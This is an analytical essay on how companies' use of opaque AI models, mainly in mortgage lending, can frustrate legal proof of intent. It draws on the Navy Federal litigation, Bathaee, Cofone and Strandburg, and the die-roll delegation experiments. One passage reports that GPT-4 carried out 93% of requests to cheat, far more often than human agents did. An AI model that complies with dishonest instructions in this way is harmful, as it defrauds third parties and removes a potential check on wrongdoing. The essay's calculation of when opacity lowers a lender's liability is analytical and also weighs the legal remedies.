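# Using Opaque AI Models to Avoid Findings of Legal Intent

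## Intent in law and what an opaque model hides

Many laws have an intent requirement, meaning that a company is liable only if it meant to cause a result or knew that the result would follow. Under other laws, liability depends on whether the company agreed with someone else, usually a competitor, to act in a certain way. Companies now leave many decisions governed by these laws, such as whom to lend to or what price to charge, to AI systems that outsiders, and sometimes the companies themselves, cannot explain. This makes intent and agreement harder to prove, so a company may come to see the lack of an explanation as an advantage.

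Suppose a mortgage lender scores applications with a machine-learning model, a program that derives its own rules from records of past loans. The model rejects Black applicants more often than white applicants with similar incomes, and one of the rejected Black applicants asks why. The loan officer says he saw only a score. The data team can list the inputs but says it cannot explain how they combined to produce the rejection. The manager who bought the system says she wanted fewer defaults and never thought about race. All of them may be telling the truth. If a loan officer had made the same decisions by hand, a lawyer could have asked that officer under oath for the reasons.

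The lender in this example is the deployer, meaning the company or public body that uses an AI system to make or guide decisions, whether or not it built the system. A system is opaque when outsiders, or the deployer itself, cannot tell why the system produced its output.

A lawsuit against Navy Federal, a large American credit union, comes close to the example. Two members sued within 72 hours of a December 2023 CNN report that Navy Federal had the widest racial gap in approval rates among the 50 largest mortgage originators, according to CU Times' *Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Navy's Alleged Racial Disparity in Mortgages* (2023). The plaintiffs now allege that Navy Federal runs every applicant's data through its own underwriting algorithm, that some of the data "can be proxies for race", and that only Navy Federal knows which variables count and how much, according to an appeals court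 opinion attached to Navy Federal Credit Union's *Application for first extension of time to file cert petition* (2026). They are alleging secrecy, whereas in the example the staff don't know either. Navy Federal has answered that ordinary credit criteria, set out in its denial letters, explain the outcomes.

### From purpose to strict liability

American law ranks states of mind, and those lower in the ranking are easier for a claimant to prove. The highest is purpose, which means the person wanted the result. Price manipulation under the Commodity Exchange Act, the federal statute on futures markets, requires purpose. *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Bathaee, 2018) cites a court that required a "conscious object" of influencing prices and dismissed a claim that alleged only knowledge that certain actions might move the market.

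The next mental state is knowledge, which means being aware of a fact, or practically certain that a result will follow, without necessarily wanting it. The federal money-laundering statute, for example, requires the defendant to know that the money came from some kind of crime. Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Under the False Claims Act, reckless disregard for the truth is enough to make a company liable for billing the government falsely.

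Negligence requires only a failure to take reasonable care, not awareness. It is the basis of ordinary accident law and of some recent legal claims about AI. *AI Accountability from the Outside In* (Petrin, 2026) describes a case over a child's suicide in which a US court found that the companies behind a chatbot had created a foreseeable risk and therefore owed a duty to take precautions. Strict liability, the lowest level, does not require even carelessness. Someone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity, such as blasting, must pay for the harm it causes even after taking every possible precaution.

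"We could not have known" is a complete answer to a charge of purpose or knowledge. It is weaker against recklessness, because a lender that noticed the risk of bias and used the model anyway was reckless even if it never confirmed the bias. A claimant alleging negligence can reply that a careful lender would have tested the model, and the answer does not help under strict liability. Opacity therefore helps a deployer most under laws that require the most proof of a state of mind. Bathaee points out that these laws also tend to carry the heaviest penalties.

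### Agreement, treatment and effect

Agreement is separate from intent. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits a "contract, combination or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. A petrol station that raises its price hoping the station across the road will follow has a clear purpose, but it has made no agreement, so section 1 does not cover it. Two stations that agree on a price can lose a civil suit whatever they hoped to achieve. In *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors in criminal antitrust cases must prove intent as well as the violation itself, though in price-fixing cases courts generally find that intent in the defendant's knowing decision to join the agreement.

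Discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment is discrimination in which a protected trait, such as race or sex, is a reason for the decision, and US law requires proof of intent. The intent need not be malicious. A lender that charges Black borrowers more because its data link race to default is treating them differently by race, even if its motive is purely commercial. Disparate impact is an unjustified unequal effect, which a claimant can prove without proving intent. The rejected applicant in the example would struggle to prove disparate treatment but would have a much better chance of proving disparate impact. A discrimination claim against a government body under the Constitution must be for disparate treatment, because the Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that a neutral law with a racially unequal effect is constitutional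 unless someone proves discriminatory intent.

Federal consumer credit rules used to cover both intentional discrimination and disparate impact, where a practice falls more heavily on a protected group. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, covered such practices "even though the creditor has no intent to discriminate", unless they met a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not reasonably meet (Steptoe, *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, removed disparate impact from it, effective 21 July 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* considers it unclear whether courts will accept the agency's reading of the statute. Claims based on disparate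 impact remain available under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, and under some state laws. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) therefore expects the change to matter most for products such as credit cards, car finance and personal loans. Discrimination claims about those products now depend more on proof of intent, so anything that makes intent hard to prove matters more.

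### How courts establish what a company knew

Nobody can observe a state of mind directly, so courts rely on other evidence, usually e-mails, memos and recorded calls. Witnesses also testify and face cross-examination. Judges and juries can infer intent from conduct, on the assumption that people generally intend the obvious consequences of what they do, and from signs of a guilty conscience, such as an attempt to intimidate a witness.

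*United States v. Coscia*, which Bathaee discusses at length, shows how these kinds of evidence can be combined to establish intent when software does the trading. Michael Coscia was a commodities trader whose software engaged in spoofing, meaning it placed large orders, let them move the market and withdrew them before anyone could fill them. The programmer testified that Coscia had asked for software that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market. The trading records supported this testimony, since Coscia's ratio of orders placed to orders filled was 1,600%, against 91% for other traders. His conviction was the first for spoofing by high-speed trading software, and a federal appeals court upheld it in 2017. It depended heavily on the programmer's account of Coscia's instructions.

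A company has no mind of its own, so the law generally attributes to it what its employees do and know in the course of their jobs. Petrin describes stricter rules in Canada and the United Kingdom, where a company is directly at fault only through people senior enough to be its "directing mind", and is liable for junior staff only as their employer. Some US courts have taken a broader approach than the general rule and added together what several employees knew, a doctrine known as collective scienter. This helps when knowledge is scattered around the firm, but it doesn't help the applicant in the example if no employee knew any part of why the model rejected Black borrowers.

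### Four sources of opacity

People use "black box" for several different problems, and a court has a different tool for each. The simplest is secrecy, where somebody understands the system but won't disclose how it works, and a court order can end it. Navy Federal's alleged refusal to disclose its variables is one example. Another is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to use a reoffending score in sentencing although neither the court nor the defendant had seen how the score worked.

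Technical complexity is a harder problem, because even full access to the system may not yield an explanation. Bathaee describes two sources of it. A deep neural network spreads each decision across thousands of simple units, none of which corresponds to a reason a person would recognise. A support vector machine, an older method, sorts cases by drawing a boundary between them. With height and weight as inputs, the boundary is a line on a graph, but with a thousand inputs nobody can picture it. Bathaee then separates weak black boxes, which an expert can probe to roughly rank the inputs by importance, from strong ones, which reveal nothing even when reverse engineered. Bathaee concedes that the strong kind is an idealisation, and most lending models are probably not that opaque. An expert with a working copy of the lender's model can change an applicant's postcode, run the application again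 and see whether the answer changes. This would give a court some evidence of how the model works, though not a full explanation.

Outsourcing divides knowledge among companies. The lender knows its applicants, the vendor knows the model, and a third firm may have supplied the data. Petrin notes that managers who use AI tools may not know the tools' design or underlying data, and that in long supply chains, several parties each contribute to the harm. The lender can then truthfully say that it does not know how the score works, and the vendor that it never saw the applicant.

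Companies update their AI models, and an expert can't later test the version that made a given decision unless somebody saved a copy of it (a snapshot). Bathaee gives the example of an investor that bought shares on the advice of its AI and later wants to prove that a company's false statements misled it. Without a snapshot, the investor's expert can't test the version that gave the advice. This is the most lasting kind of opacity, because no court order can recover a version that nobody kept, but it is also the easiest to prevent, by saving snapshots.

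### Bathaee's argument

Bathaee, a litigator with a degree in computer science, argued in 2018 that these difficulties break intent requirements altogether. The argument starts from the premise that software has no intent, so a court can look only to the people who designed or used it. This worked for older software because the programmer's instructions were evidence of what the programmer wanted, as in *Coscia*. A learning system weakens this link because its designer supplies a goal and some data, and training produces a strategy that nobody wrote down beforehand. If the model is opaque, nobody can work out the strategy by examining the model afterwards.

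Bathaee examines the consequences for three kinds of legal test. "Effect intent" tests require that someone wanted the unlawful result. Suppose a trader builds a neural network, gives it market data and a Twitter account, and tells it to make money. The network starts to place and cancel orders rapidly and to repost news items, some of them false, around the time of its trades. A share price collapses and the network profits. Investors sue for fraud, and the trader replies that he only told the network to seek profit and didn't expect the reposting. Failing to restrain the network may have been careless, but fraud requires more than carelessness.

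"Basis intent" tests concern a person's reasons. Bathaee imagines a bank that values houses with AI and publishes the valuations when it sells securities backed by the mortgages. US securities law treats a valuation as an opinion, and a speaker is generally not liable for a wrong opinion that they sincerely held. The opinion can still be misleading if the speaker left out important facts about how it was formed. An investor who suspects that the model ignored floor area would have to show how much weight it gave floor area, but could not do so because the model is opaque. Antitrust law raises the same difficulty when a dominant firm refuses to deal with a rival, because liability can depend on whether the firm had a genuine business reason. If an opaque program made the choice, a court cannot check whether the firm's stated reason was the real one.

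The remaining group, "gatekeeping intent" tests, keeps a case from starting. Bathaee's example is a judge who follows an AI system's sentencing recommendations. The system reproduces the racial bias in past sentences through postcodes, which correlate with race. A defendant can show the unequal effect, but *Washington v. Davis* also requires evidence of discriminatory intent, and the judge had no such intent. The case ends before an expert has examined the system, even if it is a weak black box.

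Causation tests fail for related reasons. Negligence law limits liability to harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen, and Bathaee argues that if the creator of a system could not foresee what it would do, a reasonable person could not either. Other rules require a link between the defendant's conduct and the claimant's loss. To sue in federal court, for example, a claimant must have an injury "fairly traceable" to that conduct, which is hard to show when nobody can say which inputs mattered. Bathaee rejects transparency standards and strict liability, and prefers to vary the test according to how transparent the system is and how closely humans supervise it.

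The argument is strongest the first time a system does something unexpected. A trader who switches the network back on after the crash knows what it does and can no longer claim surprise. That knowledge would support a charge of recklessness, and often a charge of acting knowingly. It may not be enough in constitutional discrimination cases, because the Supreme Court held in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979) that a legislature must have acted because of the harm to the group, not merely in spite of it.

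Petrin doubts that true gaps are common, because harm from AI can usually be traced to some corporate failure in design, testing or supervision. In the decisions Petrin surveys, courts mostly managed with existing law by examining what the company did rather than the machine's "conduct". Petrin accepts two exceptions: unforeseeable harm despite reasonable care, and offences that require a specific intent or knowledge that nobody behind the system had. The second exception is a narrower form of Bathaee's problem. A negligence claim may still compensate the victims in such a case, but it does not bring the criminal penalties or triple damages available under, for example, antitrust law.

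Opacity can also hurt the company that relies on it, because it harms whichever side has to give an explanation. Bathaee's investor loses for this reason. For decades, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. In 2022 the CFPB warned that a creditor could not excuse non-compliance by saying that its technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand" (O'Shaughnessy, 2023, *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*). The lender in the opening example might defeat a claim of intentional discrimination and still breach this duty, because its staff have no reasons to give.

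### Opacity at each stage of a lawsuit

A civil suit in a US federal court begins with a complaint, which the defendant usually asks the judge to dismiss. The judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and considers whether they make the claim plausible. Secrecy is most effective at this stage because the plaintiff has seen none of the defendant's files. Technical complexity hardly matters, since without access the plaintiff can't examine even a simple formula, let alone a neural network.

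Judge Leonie Brinkema dismissed the Navy Federal plaintiffs' intent claims because they had not plausibly alleged that they were qualified for the loans when they applied. Duane Morris' *Virginia Federal Court Rejects Class Claims In Navy Discrimination Suit* (2024) reports that the approval statistics alone did not show intent. The disparate impact claims went forward because they required the plaintiffs to allege only an unequal effect, a specific policy and a causal connection between them (Virginia Lawyers Weekly, 2024). The algorithm's secrecy does not explain Navy Federal's partial victory, since the missing facts concerned the applicants' own qualifications. Still, the court dismissed the intent claims before anyone outside the company had examined the algorithm.

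If the case survives, discovery follows, and each side must hand over relevant documents and make its witnesses available for questioning under oath. Secrecy then mostly stops being an obstacle, since a judge can order a company to produce trade secrets under a confidentiality order, and the parties can subpoena the vendor. The main obstacles are then complexity and missing records. But the model's opacity does not hide the e-mails in which managers discussed which system to buy and what they wanted from it.

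Because discovery can expose so much, the parties fight hard over it. In February 2026 a divided appeals court allowed the Navy Federal plaintiffs to keep seeking an injunction on behalf of a class of minority applicants. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Fourth Circuit revives class action challenging Navy Federal's mortgage lending practices* (2026), the majority reasoned that using a single algorithm for all applicants raises questions common to the class. The dissenting judge thought the allegations about a proprietary algorithm were too vague to show common questions. Navy Federal then prepared to ask the Supreme Court whether such allegations justify class discovery, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *No. 25A1132* (2026) records that its deadline to petition was extended to 9 June 2026.

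After discovery, either side can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. The judge grants it if no reasonable jury could find for the other side. A plaintiff who must prove intent needs evidence of it at this stage, and missing evidence counts against the plaintiff whatever the reason it is missing. Bathaee imagines a program that trades legitimately 90% of the time and spoofs the other 10%. Its designer can point to hundreds of thousands of legitimate trades, and without testimony like the programmer's in *Coscia*, the plaintiff may have little evidence to counter them.

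At trial, a civil plaintiff must show that intent was more likely than not, and jurors may disbelieve a manager who testifies that nobody knew what the model was doing. In a criminal case, prosecutors can use grand jury subpoenas and search warrants before they file charges, so secrecy protects a suspect much less at the outset than in a civil case. But prosecutors must prove intent beyond reasonable doubt, which is harder when nobody can explain the model.

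## Why a company might prefer a model it cannot explain

A company choosing between an interpretable model and an opaque one can roughly estimate how much money these difficulties of proof are worth to it. A model is interpretable if a person can directly follow how it gets from input to output, as with a scorecard that adds points for income and deducts them for missed payments. Opacity is deliberate if the company chose or kept it despite being able to reduce it at acceptable cost.

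### The expected-liability calculation

Suppose the mortgage lender in the opening example expects a claim for disparate treatment (the intent claim) and one for disparate impact (the effects claim). The claimant has probability p of proving intent, which would bring a penalty F, and probability q of winning the effects claim, which would bring damages D. The lender's expected liability, meaning the average it would pay over many such situations, is pF + qD.

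An opaque model lowers p by making intent harder to prove. It also raises q, because a lender facing a claim about effects has to justify its model and will struggle to justify one it can't explain. The figures below are invented, with F at $40m and D at $20m.

| | Interpretable model | Opaque model | Opaque model, with a presumption of intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of proof of intent (p) | 30% | 8% | 35% |
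| Expected penalty (pF) | $12.0m | $3.2m | $14.0m |
| Chance of losing on effects (q) | 10% | 25% | 25% |
| Expected damages (qD) | $2.0m | $5.0m | $5.0m |
| Expected liability | $14.0m | $8.2m | $19.0m |

Opacity saves the lender $8.8m on the intent claim and costs it $3m on the effects claim, a net gain of $5.8m. The lender would therefore prefer the opaque model even if it earned up to $5.8m less than the interpretable one. The last column adds a presumption of intent, which stands unless the lender disproves it. With p at 35%, opacity loses the lender $5m. If the two models earn the same, the interpretable model is better for the lender once the opaque model's p exceeds 22.5%.

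Each legal remedy for deliberate opacity changes a term in this calculation. A presumption raises p, as does a rule that treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge, because the claimant has less to prove. A duty to keep records also raises p, because it preserves evidence. Rules that don't require intent raise q or D, although in the example D would have to reach about $59m to cancel the gain. A duty to give reasons for refusing credit adds a cost that falls mainly on opaque models. Heavier penalties for intentional wrongdoing, on their own, make opacity more attractive, since doubling F to $80m doubles the saving on the intent claim to $17.6m.

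The removal of disparate impact from Regulation B also gives a company more reason to prefer an opaque model. Where borrowers can no longer bring a claim based on discriminatory effects, q falls to zero and the company gains the full $8.8m.

The result depends heavily on how far opacity lowers p. If p fell only from 30% to 25%, opacity would save $2m and cost $3m, so the lender would do better with the interpretable model. A small drop like this may be more realistic for many lending models, since an expert with access can usually probe them. The formula also leaves out legal fees, settlements and damage to the lender's reputation, and it assumes that managers know probabilities they could only guess.

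A manager who wrote the calculation down would create the kind of document that proves intent. But a company can make the same choice without anyone doing the calculation, for example if its lawyers discourage testing, or if it keeps renewing the contract for a system that has never caused legal trouble. The next section describes experiments on whether people avoid explanations in this way.

### Opacity as a principal-agent problem

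The lender counts only the costs it will bear, not the harm to the public. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg 2026) builds a general account of deliberate opacity on this gap. A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, whose interests differ and whose work is hard to observe. The paper treats the public as the principal and public bodies as its agents in the ordinary sense. It also treats private lenders, landlords and employers as the public's agents for certain purposes, because the law requires them to make their decisions without discriminating. Cofone and Strandburg acknowledge that how far such duties should extend is contested, but the argument about incentives requires only that the company's interests differ from the public's.

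The divergence first distorts the design of the system. A lender can't observe in advance who will repay, so it uses a score as a stand-in. Every stand-in makes mistakes, and the designer decides which ones to spend money on reducing. Designers tend to work on errors that someone will blame them for and neglect those that harm other people. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of PredPol, a program that predicted where crimes would occur. They report that between 99.4% and 99.9% of its predictions were false alarms, depending on the type of crime. A police department would complain if the program missed a crime, but the people it wrongly flagged had no say.

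The divergence then distorts decisions about disclosure. Revealing how a system works exposes the company to lawsuits, bad publicity and competition, while most of the benefit goes to applicants and the public. Companies will therefore tend to overstate the harm disclosure would do. A company that has skimped on its model also has more to hide, so the two distortions reinforce each other.

A company that chooses an opaque model at the design stage also largely determines what it can later disclose. Cofone and Strandburg warn that designers may strategically pick technically opaque systems for work that transparent systems could do "nearly as well". They predict this from incentives and do not document a company doing it. Their main example is Amazon's abandoned CV-screening tool, which Amazon trained on its past hiring data and which disadvantaged women. Automation had moved the biased choice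 from individual recruiters to the people who selected the data, but nothing in the account suggests that Amazon wanted a system it couldn't explain. Cofone and Strandburg are more suspicious of a company withholding information it could disclose, such as its training data or the goal it set for the system, than of technical complexity.

*Unpacking the Black Box* (2021) formally models a similar conflict, with an agent who designs a prediction algorithm and a principal who regulates its use. Its examples go beyond discrimination to cases such as a bank that might want a risk model to underestimate credit risk so that it could borrow more against the same capital.

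Cofone and Strandburg propose detecting such distortions from outside by looking at a system's error profile, which is how often it makes each kind of mistake and for whom. A model with an overall error rate of 10% might be right about 97% of one group and 65% of another. High error rates, or errors that fall mostly on a less powerful group, suggest that the designer has neglected the public's interest, and Cofone and Strandburg would let either trigger a presumption in favour of further disclosure. Inconsistency is another warning sign. If a lender's model already approves many people who later default, the lender has shown little concern about undeserved approvals, so its claim that disclosure would let applicants cheat is hard to believe.

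Error profiles are easy to disclose and reveal little to competitors. Lenders have more trouble computing them than many other deployers do, because nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Cofone and Strandburg reply that approval rates by group are still observable, and that a company unable to estimate its error rates at all has failed a minimum standard. The larger limitation is that an error profile can reveal a bad model but not why the company chose it, since a careless lender and a calculating one could have the same profile.

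### How much accuracy an interpretable model gives up

Evidence about the company's motive has to come from the alternatives it turned down. A large gain in accuracy is enough to explain choosing an opaque model, but the choice needs some other explanation if an interpretable model would have predicted defaults almost as well.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) called it a myth that a model must give up accuracy to be interpretable. Later tests on tabular data, meaning rows and columns like a bank's loan records, gave this view considerable support. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven interpretable models with seven common machine-learning models on twenty datasets and found no strict trade-off across 68,500 runs. The interpretable models were additive, meaning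 each learns a separate curve for each input and sums the results. A lender using one can plot the whole effect of income on the score.

In credit scoring, whether opaque models predict better depends on which models are compared. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) cites tests in which the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a leading additive model, performed comparably to XGBoost, which adds up hundreds of small decision trees and is much harder to follow. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 comparison of 41 methods in which ensembles, which combine many models, gained 3 to 5 points of AUC. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. That gain could be worth a lot to a large lender, but the comparison predates many of today's interpretable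 methods.

An opaque model's accuracy advantage depends heavily on which interpretable model it is compared with. In *XNNTab* (2025), XGBoost beat the best interpretable model on six of seven datasets, by 0.4 to 6.4 points on a 100-point accuracy measure, and narrowly lost on the other. It beat logistic regression, the traditional basis of credit scorecards, by under 4 points on some datasets and over 60 on another. A company that wanted to make opacity look necessary could compare its preferred model with the weakest interpretable one.

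Opaque models have recently taken the lead in tabular prediction. When *TabArena* (2025) introduced a public leaderboard for it, boosted trees such as LightGBM, a close relative of XGBoost, stood near the top. Tabular foundation models have since overtaken them. These are large neural networks trained in advance on huge numbers of tables, often synthetic ones, that can make predictions from a new table without further training. The following rows come from *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which gives the leaderboard's results for 51 datasets as of autumn 2026.

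| Method | Type | Elo rating | Average shortfall in error against the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Opaque foundation model | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| LightGBM | Opaque boosted trees | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| EBM | Interpretable additive model | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Linear model | Interpretable | 988 | 33.8% |

Elo ratings measure how often one method beats another. *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains that a 400-point lead corresponds to winning 91% of the time. LightGBM should therefore beat the EBM on about 71% of datasets, and Kumo-Tabular should beat it on about 98%. The last column measures the size of the gap, which matters more to a lender's profits. On average, the best method for a dataset has an error 20.6% lower than the EBM's. If the EBM had an AUC of 80, for example, an error 20.6% lower would mean an AUC of about 84.

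A lender that chose boosted trees over an EBM thus gained fairly little accuracy on average, while one that adopts a leading foundation model today may gain much more. Cofone and Strandburg write that the loss of performance from using explainable models "may often be small", which fits comparisons with older opaque models better than comparisons with the newest.

Researchers are also making foundation models easier to inspect. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) describes a method that uses a foundation model to find past cases similar to a new one, then fits a simple linear formula that makes the prediction. Over 386 evaluations, the method trailed the foundation model TabICLv2 by 1.1 percentage points, and it beat CatBoost, another boosted-tree method, in 266. TabICLv2 ranks well below the leaders on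 TabArena, so the method probably trails the best opaque model by more. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) changes the last step of a foundation model so that each prediction is a weighted average of past outcomes. The modified model performed about as well as existing foundation models on 55 datasets.

Both methods leave unexplained something that matters in a discrimination case. Eisenberg and colleagues' formula shows how much each input contributed to the score, but not how much it influenced which past cases counted as similar. A lender using Miftachov and colleagues' method could name the past borrowers behind a rejection, but the similarity between borrowers would still be determined by the neural network. If the network grouped applicants by neighbourhood, and so indirectly by race, the visible part of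 the model might not reveal this.

Averages over public datasets can't show how well an interpretable model would have worked for a particular lender. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no predictions such as default, it found no stable ranking of the methods, and the characteristics of a dataset did not reliably predict which would perform best. The most useful evidence is therefore the lender's own test of the opaque model against several serious interpretable candidates, using data on its own applicants. A lender that never ran such a test can't credibly say it chose the opaque model for its accuracy. Even a small measured gain from the opaque model is consistent with an innocent choice, since a profit-seeking company with no fear of lawsuits would take it too. The strongest sign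 of deliberate opacity would be a lender rejecting an interpretable model that it knew would be more profitable.

All these results concern tabular data. An employer that wants software to read CVs or conduct interviews will probably use a large language model, for which no interpretable substitute of similar ability exists. Such an employer gets better performance by choosing an opaque model, while a lender choosing among scoring models may not.

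### Cost, trade secrets and gaming

Opaque models can also be cheaper. Methods that search for the simplest possible model take much longer to train, which Billa and colleagues call an "interpretability tax." A small lender without data scientists may find it easier to use a ready-made foundation model, or to buy a score from a vendor, than to build and maintain its own additive model. This is a good reason for a small firm but a weaker one for a large bank, for which extra computing time on loan tables is a minor expense.

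Companies also invoke trade secrets, arguing that a lender would have less reason to invest in a better scoring method if rivals could copy it for free. Cofone and Strandburg accept this argument for accurate commercial systems but think companies apply it too broadly. Trade secret law normally lets competitors work out a secret by studying the product or inventing it independently. Neither is easy with a lending model, because its decisions are scattered among thousands of applicants and only the lender has the repayment data. Secrecy may therefore last much longer than the lender needs to recover its investment. A contractor building a system for a government agency has less need for secrecy, because the contract price already covers the development costs.

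The remaining justification is that people would game a system they understood. In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, Cofone and Strandburg (2019) set out when this is a serious risk. The score must be an imperfect measure of what the company cares about. Applicants must be able to change something that affects the score, and the change must be worth the effort or expense. It must also raise the score without making them better candidates. For example, a borrower can't erase a past default, and paying off debts to qualify makes the borrower safer. But moving a debt into a relative's name for a month raises the score without making the borrower any safer.

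Cofone and Strandburg give the example of a charity that wants committed staff. Applicants can easily fake commitment if the charity looks for a single ten-hour stint of volunteering. Looking for ten hours a week over five years is more accurate, and hardly anyone will fake it. A decision-maker can therefore often improve a measure instead of hiding it. Some accurate measures are still easy to evade. If police identify gang members by who enters a secret meeting place, for example, the gang can meet elsewhere.

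Protecting trade secrets and preventing applicants from gaming a model are reasons to keep outsiders from seeing it. They are much weaker reasons to use a model that the company's own staff can't explain, since a lender can keep a simple scorecard confidential and still disclose it to a court under a protective order. Complexity does add some protection, because applicants and rivals will find it harder to infer how a complicated model works from its decisions. A lender that relies on this argument should be able to say what applicants could manipulate, or what rivals could copy, if it used a confidential scorecard instead.

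## Experiments on delegation and avoided explanations

The expected-liability calculation shows that a company can gain from using a model nobody can explain, but it doesn't show whether people act on that incentive. Psychologists and economists have tested this mostly on individuals whose incentive was to avoid guilt rather than a lawsuit. Two recent projects used AI systems. One tested whether people cheat more when they can give a machine vague instructions. The other tested whether people with money at stake choose not to learn why an AI system made its prediction.

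### Moral wiggle room

Dana, Weber and Kuang introduced the phrase "moral wiggle room" in 2007 for the freedom to act selfishly without having to see oneself as selfish. Participants in their experiment chose between an equal split of money with a stranger and a split that gave them slightly more and the stranger much less. Most chose the equal split when they could see both payoffs. When they had to click a button to see the stranger's payoff, many didn't, although it was free, and selfish choices became more common.

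People can also pass an unpleasant decision to someone else. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Bartling and Fischbacher let participants either divide money themselves or hand the choice to another player. When the other player chose the unfair division, the people who lost out mostly punished that player rather than the one who had delegated.

### Delegating a lie to a machine

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) replaced the other player with a computer program. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen, reported each result and earned one US cent per point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who claimed ten sixes earned 60.

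Study 1 randomly assigned 597 participants to four ways of reporting die rolls. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the other three had to instruct a program to do it. The rules group specified which number the program should report for each possible roll. The training-data group chose one of three sets of example reports: one honest, one sometimes inflated and one with every roll reported as a six. The goal group set a seven-step dial running from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". Study 2 repeated this with 801 participants but let people in the three program groups report for themselves if they preferred. The results were almost identical to those of Study 1, though the Study 2 figures for programs cover only the people who chose to delegate.

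| How participants reported | Honest participants, approximately | 95% confidence interval, Study 1 | 95% confidence interval, Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
| Program, explicit rules | 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| Program, choice of training data | 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
| Program, goal on a dial | 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by plausible deniability. To cheat with explicit rules, a participant has to write down that a one should become a six. A participant who picks a training set only endorses a pattern, and the program produces the individual false reports. Someone who turns the dial to profit has stated an ordinary-sounding goal and can tell themselves that the program chose the method. Bathaee's trader, who asked a neural network only for profit, has the same excuse, but Coscia gave his programmer instructions too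 explicit to allow it.

The researchers showed the training sets to a separate group and asked how a program trained on each set would behave. The most common prediction was correct for every set. Most participants who chose a dishonest set therefore seem to have known roughly what they would get, and the vague interface let them avoid saying it explicitly.

The 15% figure somewhat exaggerates how many people wanted to cheat, because only one of the seven dial settings counted as honest and even the setting next to it counted as partial cheating. But the main findings held when the researchers analysed the size of the reported numbers, and when they changed the labels on the dial. Deniability can't explain why honesty fell from 95% to 75% among people who wrote explicit rules, a drop the researchers had not expected. Handing over the task seems to make cheating easier even when the instructions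 are plain. The researchers asked participants about guilt and responsibility but found no clear pattern, so their explanation rests on the differences between the interfaces and not on any direct measure of what participants felt.

Some results count against the idea that people seek out deniability. Köbis and colleagues predicted that more participants in Study 2 would delegate when the interface was vague, but about half delegated with each interface: 104 of 195 with rules, 103 of 201 with training data and 99 of 200 with the dial. Participants took advantage of a vague interface when they were given one, but its vagueness did not make them more likely to delegate. A company that picks an opaque model for legal reasons would be choosing it for its opacity. Study 2 tests for that kind of choice only indirectly, because participants could not choose between a vague interface and an explicit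 one.

A supplementary study more closely resembles how a company buys software. Participants chose an agent after seeing how it had reported past rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. A lender makes a similar choice when it picks a vendor because the vendor's scores have been profitable, without asking how they made money.

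In Study 3, 390 participants wrote instructions in their own words, once for a human agent and once for a large language model. Participants said about 25% of their instructions asked for some cheating, about the same share as with explicit rules. The study found no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. A similar study of tax evasion, in which a 35% tax on participants' earnings went to the Red Cross, found a small difference. On average, participants wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a human to declare 85.0%. Cheating thus depended far more on how vaguely people could give instructions than on whether the agent was a machine. A typical credit model is among the vaguer interfaces because developers train it with data and a goal.

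Machine agents obeyed dishonest requests much more often than human agents did. In the die-roll task, humans carried out 42% of requests for full cheating and GPT-4 carried out 93%, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's research summary, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. The figures for tax evasion were 26% and 61%. The language models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones. An employee who refuses a dishonest instruction is a potential witness in court, and no such witness exists when a company gives the job to software. However, Köbis and colleagues point out that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. The dial setting or the prompt may stay on file for years, unlike a spoken hint to a colleague.

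### Declining to see the explanation

The programs in the die-roll experiments were simple, and participants could not ask how they worked. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) tested whether people want an explanation when they can have one. The setting was consumer lending. The sample was 2,512 people recruited online, according to *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026).

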